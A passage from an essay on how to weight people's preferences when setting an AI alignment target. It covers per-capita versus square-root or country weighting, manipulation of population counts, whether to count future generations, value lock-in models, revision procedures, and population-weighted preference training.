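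The rule treats individuals very unequally. Each German would have about 17 times as much influence as each Indian, and each of the roughly 10,000 people in Tuvalu would have about 150,000 times as much. Nothing about Tuvaluans seems to justify this. The rule also does little for minorities within a country, who may have more in common with people across the border than with their own government.

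A defender could use countries as a check instead of as the main count. Swiss constitutional amendments, for example, need a majority of both voters and cantons. A developer could likewise adopt a contested default only if most people and most countries supported it. A chatbot still has to answer when the two majorities disagree, so the developer would need a fallback, such as the balanced replies that Zhang and colleagues' participants tended to prefer.

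### Penrose's square-root rule

Degressive weighting is a compromise that gives larger countries more total weight than smaller ones, but less per person. The European Parliament uses a version of it. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, so Malta has roughly nine times as many seats per person.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the best-known degressive rule in 1946 for a world assembly of nations. He wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of changing the assembly's decision. Each country holds a yes-or-no vote among its citizens, and its delegate casts the country's full weight for the winning side. A citizen changes the assembly's decision only if their vote decides the national result and their country's vote then decides the result in the assembly.

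The first chance is easy to estimate if everyone votes independently and is equally likely to choose yes or no. In a country with n voters, one person's vote is decisive when the others split evenly. For large n, the probability of this is about

√(2 / (πn))

If voters choose between two options by fair coin flip, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and about 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. Each voter in a country with 100 times as many voters therefore has a tenth of the influence, not a hundredth.

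The chance that a country's vote decides the result in the assembly is roughly proportional to its weight W, as long as there are many countries and none dominates. A citizen's total influence is therefore roughly proportional to W/√n. To give citizens of every country the same influence, W has to be proportional to √n.

The rule assumes that people within a country vote independently, but they share religions, schools and news, so their opinions tend to move together. Suppose that, because of these shared influences, a country's level of support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The number of yes votes among the other n − 1 voters is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1, so the chance of an exact tie is 1/n. A citizen's influence becomes proportional to W/n, and Penrose's method of equalizing influence leads to per-capita weighting, with W proportional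 to population.

A more basic problem for alignment is that Penrose assumes countries vote as blocs, and preference data don't have to be combined that way. If 65% of Indians prefer one reply and 35% prefer another, a developer can divide India's weight between the replies in those proportions. Each person's influence is then their country's weight divided by its population (W/n), so square-root weights would give each German about four times the influence of each Indian. Penrose's argument fits only a process in which each country first settles on a single position, such as national panels voting on a shared list of principles.

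Wanting enough data from small countries is not a good reason to give them extra weight, since a developer can hire extra raters there and still weight the results by population. There may be other good arguments for degressive weighting, which gives small countries more weight per person than large ones. For example, a developer who is unsure whether to weight people equally or countries equally might reasonably choose a weighting between the two.

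The table compares the rules for five countries, using the UN's medium variant as given in INED's *Projections by countries*. The weights are shares of the five countries' total, and some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Country | Population, 2025 (millions) | Population, 2100 (millions) | Per-capita, 2025 | Per-capita, 2100 | Square-root, 2025 | Square-root, 2100 | Equal-country, both years |
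|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 1,505 | 65.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 35.2% | 20% |
| United States | 347 | 421 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 238 | 477 | 10.6% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 19.8% | 20% |
| DR Congo | 113 | 431 | 5.0% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 20% |
| Germany | 84 | 71 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 20% |

Per-capita weighting is the most sensitive to demographic change. By 2100 it moves 15.6 percentage points of weight from India, the United States and Germany to Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Square-root weighting moves 10.3 points and equal-country weighting moves none. The Congolese share nearly triples under per-capita weighting but grows by about 60% under square-root weighting.

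The choice of weighting rule can matter far more than the change in population. In Pew's 2025 figures for India, Nigeria, Kenya and Germany, the average share of people who call divorce morally unacceptable is 39% if the countries count equally, 51% if they are weighted by the square root of their population, and 60% if they are weighted by population. The rule therefore determines whether disapproval of divorce is a minority or majority view. Using 2100 populations instead of today's changes the population-weighted average by less than one percentage point. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that choosing an aggregation procedure is a moral decision, not a neutral technical step.

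### Weighting by effect

None of these rules weights people by how much a system affects them. An AI agent that schedules a German company's lorries in Lagos will affect traffic, noise and air quality for people who have never used it. Per-capita weighting counts their preferences, but it gives the same weight to the preferences of people in Brazil and Japan, whom the lorries don't affect.

Under the all-affected principle in democratic theory, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Under the narrower all-subjected principle, they should have a say in decisions they have to obey. Seth Baum notes that the all-subjected principle is enough to justify women's suffrage, while the all-affected principle appears in proposals for democracy across national borders. Much of what AI agents do to bystanders falls under only the all-affected principle, since the people of Lagos feel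 the effects of the lorry schedule without having to obey it.

Konya and colleagues accept a version of this. They would have a system that affects everyone follow the will of all humanity, and a system that affects only some people follow the will of those people. A developer could go further and make each person's weight proportional to their stake, s:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

This would solve the problem of the five children, because the sick child's stake is much greater than the value of four toys. It would also limit how far people can control each other's private lives. A stranger may disapprove of a woman's divorce, but the advice she gets will affect her far more than it affects the stranger.

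The principle is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly whom a decision affects until they know the options. One lorry schedule might affect people near the port, and another people in a suburb. Almost any decision also affects many people slightly, so the principle may include nearly everyone.

It is also hard to agree on what counts as an effect. The woman's relatives may say that a chatbot which treats divorce as a private matter weakens their family and their faith. In deciding whether to count this as a harm, a developer largely decides whether to accept the relatives' view of marriage. Measuring stakes therefore brings back the moral disagreement that the weights were supposed to settle. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

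A simpler version avoids some of this by using effects only to decide whom to include, then counting everyone included once. The developer makes a yes-or-no judgment about each group of people instead of measuring each person's stake. For the Lagos agent, those included would be mostly people in Lagos. For the defaults and refusals of a chatbot used worldwide, they would be nearly everyone, so the weights would be per capita. This seems the most defensible of the rules for behaviour that people have to share. Its main weakness is that someone with a great deal at stake still counts only once, which makes protections for individuals more important.

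### Changing who there is to count

If weights follow the number of people, someone could gain influence by changing that number. Seth Baum has the fullest treatment of this problem. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits whoever takes it, so it includes teaching ethics as well as rigging elections. He classifies manipulations by which of the three decisions they affect (standing, measurement or aggregation) and by whether they happen while someone is designing the system or once it is in use. His examples include:

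| | During design | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Counting only allies | Killing rivals |
| Measurement | Asking loaded questions | Forcing rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymandering | None |

Killing is the most extreme case. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a very powerful system and, with good intentions, designs it to follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's population, and the system adopts the killers' values. Baum thinks that laws against murder and the scale of killing required make this unlikely for ordinary systems. But a state might consider it if the AI were powerful enough, and might badly misjudge the consequences. Similarly, governments planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter.

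Past killings affect who is alive to be counted. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they would be a much larger share of humanity, and that the world's combined values would probably put more weight on nature and future generations. Nobody can say what the numbers would have been, partly because imported diseases caused many of the deaths. An alignment target therefore can't correct for the killings precisely, but it could guarantee small peoples a minimum say. Coyne mentions a similar idea, that minorities should perhaps have some influence even when they are too few to qualify for representation by numbers alone.

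Fertility policy works more slowly. Baum's examples are Israel, where policy has long aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised some of their people. But raising the birth rate is a very inefficient way to influence an AI system. If a country with 7.5 million births a year, roughly as many as Nigeria, raised that number by 10% for 25 years, it would gain about 19 million people, or 0.2% of humanity. Most population growth isn't manipulation even under Baum's broad definition, because parents rarely have children to influence aggregated preferences. Giving a Nigerian child less weight because her country is growing quickly would punish her for other people's decisions.

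Copied AI systems are a much more serious threat to a headcount. If AI systems had standing, Baum notes, someone could gain control of the outcome by copying software onto new hardware. It would take about 8.2 billion copies to match the human population, and a single cyberattack might change every copy's values at once. Baum suggests that this vulnerability could be a reason to deny AI systems standing. A less drastic rule would count all copies of a system as one, but someone would then have to decide how different two copies must become before they count separately.

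Per-capita weighting gives no grounds for objecting to the worst of these manipulations. Baum points out that if only living adults have standing, killing people doesn't make the count less accurate, because the dead no longer have views to include. The objection to killing has to come from existing law or from an ethical theory that doesn't depend on counting preferences. Among other options, he suggests a hybrid in which an AI system mainly promotes people's experienced wellbeing and follows public preferences only where doing so reduces wellbeing only slightly. That would remove most of the gain from killing opponents, but the designers would have to choose a theory of wellbeing, and many people would reject whichever one they chose.

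Developers could also fix every country's weight at its population on some past date, which would remove any reward for later killings or births. But this would keep the Democratic Republic of the Congo's weight at 1.4% even once it had 4.2% of the world's people. A narrower rule could let births and ordinary deaths change the weights, but give the weight of people killed in an atrocity to the survivors of their community. The killers would then gain much less, without any loss to growing countries.

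The other weighting rules can be manipulated too, often more easily. Fake accounts can inflate a count of users. A country can double its combined weight by splitting in two under equal-country weighting, or into four equal parts under the square-root rule, because 4 × √(n/4) = 2√n. Baum notes that American parties' positions on statehood for Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia have matched their own political interests. Per-capita weights don't change when borders do, and as long as only humans count, a group would find it hard to increase its weight quickly.

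Developers have the easiest way to manipulate the result. Baum warns that designers can compare several ethically defensible rules and pick the one that gives the answer they already wanted. With the four-country figures on divorce, a designer could choose equal-country weighting to get a permissive default or per-capita weighting to get a traditional one, and could cite respectable arguments for either choice. A developer can make this harder by publishing the rule and the reasons for it before anyone calculates what it implies.

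## Deciding whether to weight future people now or revise the weights later

Per-capita weights depend on which year's population the developer counts. Africa gets a weight of 19% if the developer counts people alive today, and about 37% using the UN's projection for 2100. The developer can give projected people some weight now, or can count only the living and update the weights as the population changes. Which policy is better depends on whether people not yet born have a claim to be counted, and on how long a target set today will last.

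### The case for counting people not yet born

Baum argues that future people could vastly outnumber the living, because Earth should stay habitable for a few billion more years. If only the present generation has standing, an AI system may use up resources and pollute the planet at the expense of everyone who comes later. Leaving out today's children matters less, because their parents have standing and care about them, while people generally care less about later generations.

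Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, set out a broader version of this argument, known as longtermism. It has three premises. People's welfare matters equally whenever they live. There may be a great many future people, about 10¹⁴ on a cautious estimate, or more than 10,000 for each person alive now. And we can predictably affect how their lives go, while they can't defend their interests through politics or markets. Barrett and Schmidt tentatively conclude that improving the long-term future should be a key priority for anyone designing institutions. They also ask how compelling an ideal of democracy is if it "disenfranchises most people, namely all those still to come".

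Counting 10¹⁴ future people equally with the living would be a strange way to set weights, because everyone alive today would share less than 0.01% of the total and whoever spoke for the unborn would have the rest. The estimate also doesn't help with regional weights, since nobody knows where those people will live or what they will think about issues such as divorce. The longtermist argument gives much better support to the claim that future people's basic interests matter, such as having a habitable planet. A developer can protect those interests without forecasting anyone's opinions.

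### Why the unborn are hard to count

The economist Stephen Marglin, whom Baum quotes, thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who are "presently members of the body politic". On this view, future people benefit from democratic decisions only if living people choose to help them.

Barrett and Schmidt describe a related argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman. Present governments don't rule over future people, he says, because future people can repeal or change any law passed now. If he is right, the principle that people should have a say in the decisions they have to obey does not cover the unborn. But his argument depends on later people being able to undo earlier decisions. A parliament in 2080 can repeal a law from 2026, but might find it much harder to change the values of AI systems that by then run much of the economy.

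Even if future people have a claim to be counted, nobody can ask them what they want. Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone available describes what an absent person would want, much as an absent voter has a trusted friend vote for them. It isn't clear who should be the proxy for a woman who will be born in Kinshasa in 2080. A Congolese teenager, a Congolese grandfather and a UN official would probably give different answers about divorce.

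Simply raising the Democratic Republic of the Congo's weight from 1.4% to its projected 4.2% would make living Congolese people proxies for future ones. Each would count three times as much as their current numbers warrant, on the doubtful assumption that their grandchildren will agree with them.

What future people want will also depend on what developers build now. Baum gives the extreme case of "posthumans", people whom technology has radically altered. In one poll, most Americans opposed a range of such alterations, so a very powerful AI that followed the preferences of living humans might never allow posthumans to exist. But if posthumans had standing, their wish to exist would favour creating them. A more ordinary case is a generation that grows up with chatbots that treat divorce as a private decision, and comes to agree. A developer who counted that generation's approval in advance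 would be counting approval that its own chatbots helped produce.

A further difficulty is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Our actions now affect which people will exist, as well as how well off they will be. Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's advice to leave her husband, and later has a child with someone else. If the chatbot had persuaded her to stay, she might have had a different child with her husband. Neither child can say that the advice made them worse off, because with different advice they would never have been born. A chatbot default used by a billion people would influence who marries whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive could be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

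Barrett and Schmidt note that this may undermine the use of the all-affected principle for future people, and they describe several replies. One is that we may owe it to people not to bring them into existence below some decent standard of living, or in conditions that will violate their rights. Another is that our duties may be to whoever makes up the next generation, rather than to particular individuals. A third is that a world with worse lives is a worse world, even if nobody in it has a personal complaint.

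These replies to the non-identity problem seem good enough to show that future people matter. They support duties to future people, but a preference-based target needs something more specific, a preference between two AI responses that the developer can weight. The non-identity problem is therefore a better argument against counting the unborn as if they were voters than against caring about them.

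Future people would still have some protection if they were left out of the count. Gabriel points out that a system aligned with living people's preferences will show concern for future people to the extent that the living do. Barrett and Schmidt cite some evidence of that concern from a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople said the law should protect future people much more than it does.

Gabriel expects this concern to weaken for more distant generations, and therefore prefers to say that future people matter in their own right. The arithmetic of discounting supports him. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a harm 25 years away counts about half as much as the same harm today, one in 2100 about a ninth as much, and one 300 years away almost nothing. Living people's concern may be enough for the period that population projections cover fairly well, but it won't be enough for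 the billions of years in Baum's argument.

### Pettigrew's past, present and future selves

People face a small version of this problem whenever they expect their own values to change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to charity once he retires. He wants to accept now, but he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision.

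Pettigrew proposes that we think of a person as something like a corporation made up of past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all and later hands over to a successor. It should use its own beliefs about what will happen, but judge each outcome by a weighted average of how much the different selves value it:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

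Suppose Fernando's present self values the donation at 8 and the inheritance at 5, while his retired self values them at 3 and 9. If the present self has weight α and the retired self has weight 1 − α, the donation scores 8α + 3(1 − α) and the inheritance scores 5α + 9(1 − α). The donation scores higher only if α is more than two-thirds.

A developer could treat humanity the same way, with the living as the chief executive and future generations as later selves. The analogy supports giving the unborn some weight, because today's decisions will affect them. It also helps with the worry about a developer creating its own supporters. Pettigrew discusses the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She will love whichever child she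 has and be glad she didn't have the other.

Deborah will be glad if she conceives now, but that is no reason to do it, since she will be just as glad if she waits. Pettigrew would have her compare how much each possible future self would value the life that self gets. In the example, both selves would value their lives equally, so her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter. Similarly, if people raised with permissive chatbots and people raised with traditional ones would be equally happy with what they got, their approval gives no reason to choose one kind over the other, and people alive now have to decide.

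The analogy fails for setting the weights. Pettigrew thinks a self should count for more if it is closely connected to the present one, for instance through shared memories, shared values or past sacrifices. Sharing values is a reasonable test for how much Fernando should care about his retired self. But applied to generations, it would give the most weight to future people who agree with us, which would mostly reinforce the views of the living.

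The book also assumes, for simplicity, that a person has the same number of selves in every possible future, whereas the size of future generations varies and partly depends on what people do now. Even for individuals, the proposal doesn't fix the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his argument on Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that the present self must give future selves some weight but that there is "a lot of wiggle room" about how much. His argument gives a developer a reason not to ignore future people, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

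### How quickly the weights go out of date

For most models, population change during the model's life hardly matters. Africa's share of the world's population is projected to rise by 18 percentage points in about 75 years, or 0.24 points a year. If a developer replaces a model after two years, the right weight for Africa will have risen by about half a point in that time. In the invented pool used earlier, where 2% of raters lived in Africa, Africa's share of raters is 17 points below its current share of the world's population, a gap equal to about 70 years of the projected change.

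A developer who wants to include future people can count everyone who will live under the target, for as long as they live under it:

weight of region r = person-years lived in r while the target is in use / all person-years lived in that period

If a region's share of the world's population rises steadily over the period a target lasts, its weight is roughly the average of its shares at the start and end of that period. Africa would get 19.2% for a target that lasts two years, 22% for one that lasts 25 years, and 28% for one that lasts until 2100. Counting only the living gives Africa 19%, so including future people barely changes its weight in a two-year target.

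Part of the old target can carry over to a new model, however, because developers may reuse old preference data or use one model to label data for the next. Suppose that every two years, a new target takes 80% of its weight from the previous one and 20% from fresh data. The average judgment behind it will be about eight years old, and Africa's share will have risen by about 2 points in that time, which is still a small error. But reusing old data would make the present gap much slower to fix. If the old target gave Africa 2% and all the fresh data gave it 19%, Africa's weight would be 5.4% after the first replacement and only about 13% after ten years.

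The case for projected weights is much stronger if a choice made now might last for most of the century. The usual reason to think it could is that very capable AI might fix values for a long time. If such systems arrive within a few years, Africa's share of the world's population will hardly have changed, and any values they fix may be the ones in the preference data that developers are collecting now.

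Even a small chance that a target will last for decades can have a large effect on the weights. Suppose a target has a 95% chance of lasting two years and a 5% chance of lasting 75. Its expected life is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 75 = 5.65 years, and about two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case in which it lasts 75 years. Weighting by expected person-years would then give Africa about 25% of the weight.

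This is a serious argument for weighting future people now, but the extra 6 points would go to Africans alive today, whose views may not match those of later generations. On a question where Africa and the rest of the world are 40 points apart, those 6 points would move the average by only 2.4 points. In the earlier invented example, plausible changes in values moved it by about 12 points. A target that lasts until 2100 would therefore probably be wrong mainly because people's values had changed, and projected population weights can't correct for that. Making the target easier to revise would deal with both kinds of error. A developer should use long-run weights only for a commitment it can't undo, and should avoid such commitments if possible.

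### Whether today's values could become locked in

How much effort revision deserves depends on how likely values are to persist. Barrett and Schmidt expect some persistence because institutions tend to reproduce themselves, and they note that the US Constitution still constrains decisions more than two centuries after its adoption. They add that a very powerful AI might keep the goals it started with, and that surveillance technology might help a dictator stay in power for a very long time. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such lasting effects are likely soon, through mechanisms that give people more control over the future and make disruption less common.

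The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more sceptical. He argues that human extinction is permanent, while attempts to improve values and institutions are far more vulnerable to "wash-out", in which later events cancel their effects. Recent history supports him somewhat, since American opinion on same-sex marriage reversed within a generation. But nobody then was getting daily advice from an AI system trained on older opinions, so the past may be a poor guide.

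Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind use a mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) to study what that advice might do. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The model represents a person's values as a list of numbers, V, and the assistant's estimate of them as a second list, M. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. E can drift slowly or jump, as it might after a technological breakthrough.

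At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ is the fraction of the gap between M and V that the assistant closes at each step. If V is 1, M starts at 0 and λ is 0.1, then M is 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. An assistant with a low λ therefore relies on outdated information about its user.

The person's values change too. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the rule is

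V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

The last term is learning from experience, which moves people towards the values that suit their circumstances. The middle term is the assistant's influence, which pulls people back towards the values the assistant has on record for them. The paper calls α "alignment strength", an unusual use of the phrase to mean how strongly the assistant influences its user.

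If E drifts at a steady speed v, the rest of the system eventually moves at that speed as well. For M to keep up, the gap between V and M must be v/λ. The assistant then pulls the person back by αv/λ at each step, so learning has to make up for this as well as for the drift. That requires

w(E − V) = v + αv/λ

and so

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the person would lag behind by v/w. The assistant multiplies that lag by 1 + α/λ, so strong influence does much less damage if the assistant updates quickly. The lag doubles when α and λ are both 0.1, and becomes eleven times as large when α is 0.5 and λ is 0.05.

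Tomašev and colleagues found the same pattern after sudden changes. They measured how long people took to regain 90% of their previous utility, a score for how well their values fit their circumstances. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In another run, they introduced an extreme change at step 30. People with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α at 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended at step 150. Those people also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model stop using an assistant only when it disagrees with them, and here person and assistant were out of date in the same way. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

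"Lock-in" is arguably too strong a word for these results, because the strongly influenced group adjusts slowly but still adjusts. The paper also proves that the basic system always settles after a shock and that the assistant eventually catches up with its user. With the other parameters at their default values, the equations imply that the strongly influenced people, with α at 0.5, would close about 63% of the gap in those 120 steps, compared with about 94% for people with α at 0.1.

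Some extensions of the model have more lasting effects. In one, society's conditions themselves depend partly on what people value, for example because institutions follow public opinion. Assistants then slow down the people, and the people slow down the institutions, which the researchers call "double stagnation". If κ is how quickly institutions respond to public opinion, society as a whole moves at

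v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, this is half of v when assistants have no influence, a third of v when α equals λ, and a twelfth of v when α is ten times λ.

The extension that matters most for a shared alignment target adds fixed values, C, chosen by the developer. Each assistant's estimate then settles somewhere between its user's values and C. This pulls every user towards C, and the pull doesn't fade as long as the developer leaves C unchanged. For example, suppose two groups' circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and C is 0. If α, λ and the developer's pull on the assistant are all 0.1, w is 0.05, and the groups don't influence each other, they end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them.

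This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a target later by surveying people again. Both groups would have moved towards the developer's values, and the developer might take this as evidence that it had chosen well. If today's weights put C close to the values of rich countries, later surveys could understate how much Africans would otherwise have disagreed.

The model shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is. Nobody has measured α for real chatbots. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI can change people's views. In one, short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Those conversations were designed to persuade, so they don't show how strongly an ordinary assistant holds people to their existing values.

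The researchers acknowledge other limits. In the simulations nobody is born or dies, so the results apply only within a generation. Demographic change happens mostly through births and deaths, and new generations might either escape old values or absorb them from assistants in childhood. They also assume that E is the right direction. If society were turning against basic rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might do some good.

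Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing α and raising λ whenever a person's values fall behind E, and in the simulations doing both speeds up recovery. In practice, though, someone would have to decide which values suit the times, and a developer with that power would gain influence over its users. Updating from what people actually say is safer, though less elegant.

### A procedure for revising the weights

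A revision procedure has to distinguish lasting changes in public opinion from temporary fluctuations. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to test ways for the public to help govern AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found opinion changing often, sometimes from one day to the next. It concludes that a process should be thorough enough to find people's more fundamental values, but sensitive or frequent enough to notice real change. Participants seem to want revision, since an average of 85% in one team's sessions supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly.

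Population shares, preferences and the weighting rule change at different speeds, so it makes sense to revise them separately. The intervals and thresholds below are judgment calls, but each has a reason.

| What may change | When to check it | What triggers a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | Every new model | A region's representation ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.25 | Staff, using a published formula |
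| Preferences | A full survey every five years, with smaller yearly ones | Two surveys in a row show the same shift | Staff, with outside auditors |
| The weighting rule and who has standing | Every ten years | The rule expires | A randomly selected assembly |

Population shares change slowly. If Africa supplied 19% of the data and developers kept the same mix of raters, its representation ratio would take about 20 years to fall to 0.8. If a ratio leaves the range, it will nearly always be because the developer has changed its recruitment. The developer should then hire more raters from the underrepresented region before training the next model.

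Estimates of people's preferences should be revised less often than the news might suggest. A typical national survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about 4.2. Even if opinion moved by 1.5 points a year, as American opinion on same-sex marriage did, the change would take nearly three years to exceed that margin, or nearly six if each survey's margin were 6 points, as it may be in Nigeria. Detecting a single year's change would require about eight times as many respondents as a typical survey has. The smaller yearly surveys are useful mainly for spotting sudden shocks, such as a war or a new law. Waiting for a second survey to confirm a shift keeps the default from changing in a moment of public anger, but it also delays welcome changes.

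The surveys should include people who rarely use AI, partly because their preferences count too. OpenAI reports that some teams' online recruits were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that most teams struggled to reach people without good internet access. Including people who rarely use AI also helps show whether the model itself is influencing users' views. If heavy users move towards a chatbot's default view on divorce, but similar people who rarely use it don't, the developer shouldn't treat the change as fresh support for that view. Heavy and light users differ in other ways, so interviewing the same people several times is a better way to see who changes.

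The weighting rule needs more protection than the other two, because whoever can change it can change every result. Staff shouldn't be able to change it, since they can calculate which rule would produce the answers they want. An assembly drawn at random from the population the target serves would have a better claim to decide. The developer would have to choose how to select the first assembly, but later assemblies could change that method.

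Giving a weighting rule an expiry date makes revision routine. *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open, and a weighting rule that lapses after ten years would be one. The developer has to say in advance what happens if an assembly can't agree on a replacement. If the old rule continued, anyone who liked it would have a reason to block agreement. A better fallback is a short extension followed by a new assembly with different members.

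No assembly should have the power to abolish later reviews. Barrett and Schmidt argue that when we are unsure which values are correct, we should be cautious about fixing any of them for a long time. Beckman's argument for counting only the living also depends on their successors being free to change the rules. Some jurisdictions already have ombudspeople for future generations. A similar official could represent future people here, with no vote on the weights but with the power to delay any decision that would make the target harder to revise, such as deleting the records of where raters lived or giving a system control over its own retraining. The official would only need to make sure that later generations can still change the default, which doesn't require guessing what a woman born in Kinshasa in 2080 will think about divorce.

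## Training a model on the chosen weights

Standard training adds up the loss on every comparison, so a region's influence equals its share of the comparisons. A developer who wants to weight regions differently has to change that sum. The developer also has to decide what the model should do when weighted opinion is divided, and on close questions that decision can matter more than the weights.

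### Weighting raters instead of comparisons

If rater i judged N_i pairs of replies, her average loss is

L_i = (sum of the losses on her comparisons) / N_i

and the developer trains the model to minimise

L = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Taking each rater's average first gives someone who judged 500 pairs no more influence than someone who judged ten. The weights w_i then correct the mix of people. To give a region a chosen share of the total weight, the developer divides that share equally among the region's raters. In the invented pool of 1,000 raters, a 19% share for Africa gives each of its 20 raters a weight of 0.19/20 and everyone else a weight of 0.81/980, so one African rater counts as much as about 11.5 others.

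Large weights reduce the effective sample size, as before. Equalising raters' total weights also lets a single careless judgment carry a person's whole weight if she judged only one pair.

The formula sets a region's weight over the whole dataset, not on each subject. If none of the 20 African raters saw a prompt about divorce, Africa has no direct influence on what the model learns about divorce, whatever its official weight. This is a risk in datasets like PRISM, where people hold their own conversations with the models. A developer can avoid it by having raters from every region judge a common set of prompts and by checking the weights separately for each contested subject.

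### A lottery over representative panels

Organisers of citizens' assemblies also start with an unbalanced pool of volunteers, then draw members at random, subject to quotas. Democratic Preference Optimization applies this procedure to preference data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used this method to make PRISM's raters resemble US adults.

The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A category's share of the panel could differ from its target by at most a tenth of the target, so a group making up 20% of US adults had to fill between 18% and 22% of the places. Each quota applied to only one attribute, so a panel could have enough women and enough young people but too few young women.

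The pool had 1,394 raters, but the largest panel that met every quota had 145 members, because some groups had too few raters to fill their quotas in a larger one. The invented pool has only 20 Africans, so a panel that is exactly 19% African can have no more than 105 members.

Many different panels can meet the quotas, so a program assigns each one a probability of being drawn. The program first makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the next least likely rater's, and so on. Raters with identical attributes get identical chances. For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel from this lottery and trained a model only on its members' judgments. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone's judgments and set each rater's weight equal to her chance of selection, π_i.

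On average, the two objectives are the same. The loss for a hard panel is the sum of its members' average losses, divided by 145. Over many draws, rater i is on the panel a fraction π_i of the time, so the expected loss is

(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145

Every panel has 145 members, so the chances add up to 145. The expected loss is therefore the weighted loss given earlier, with w_i = π_i. Since every possible panel meets the quotas, the weighted pool meets them too.

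The researchers used direct preference optimization to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models against 75 principles for chatbots from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 Americans had proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the largest model. An answer earns four points for ranking first of five and none for ranking last.

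| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the smaller models. In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's did so 52.0% of the time.

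Representativeness alone can't explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one, since their objectives are equal on average. The researchers may have happened to draw a panel that suited the yardstick. Repetition may also have helped, because every model received the same number of updates, enough for two passes through the full data but about 20 through the hard panel's small share of it. The hard panel still came first when the researchers cut its updates by more than a third, but they drew only one panel. Training on several would show how much of its lead was luck.

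The soft panel is the better test of weighting because it used the same comparisons as the unweighted model. Its advantage was small and came from two combined changes, evening out the influence of heavy and light raters and correcting the demographics.

These results don't show that weighting to the world's population works. The target was US adults, Americans wrote the principles used for scoring, and the quotas did not include nationality. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, yet the panel scored better on those principles than PRISM's American sample. Either the principles measure something other than distinctively American values, or the way the researchers selected and trained on the panel mattered more than where its members lived. A test of global weighting would need regional quotas, enough raters in each region to fill them, and principles that people in those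 regions had helped to write.

### Why standard training follows the Borda rule

The weights set how much each person counts, but an aggregation rule must still determine what the model should say when 52% of the weighted public wants one answer and 48% wants another. Standard training has such a rule built in.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by their Borda score. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. If a reply wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward improves the fit, so fitting stops only when each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards then rank replies by how often they actually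 win. The result is exact only with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every reply its own score.

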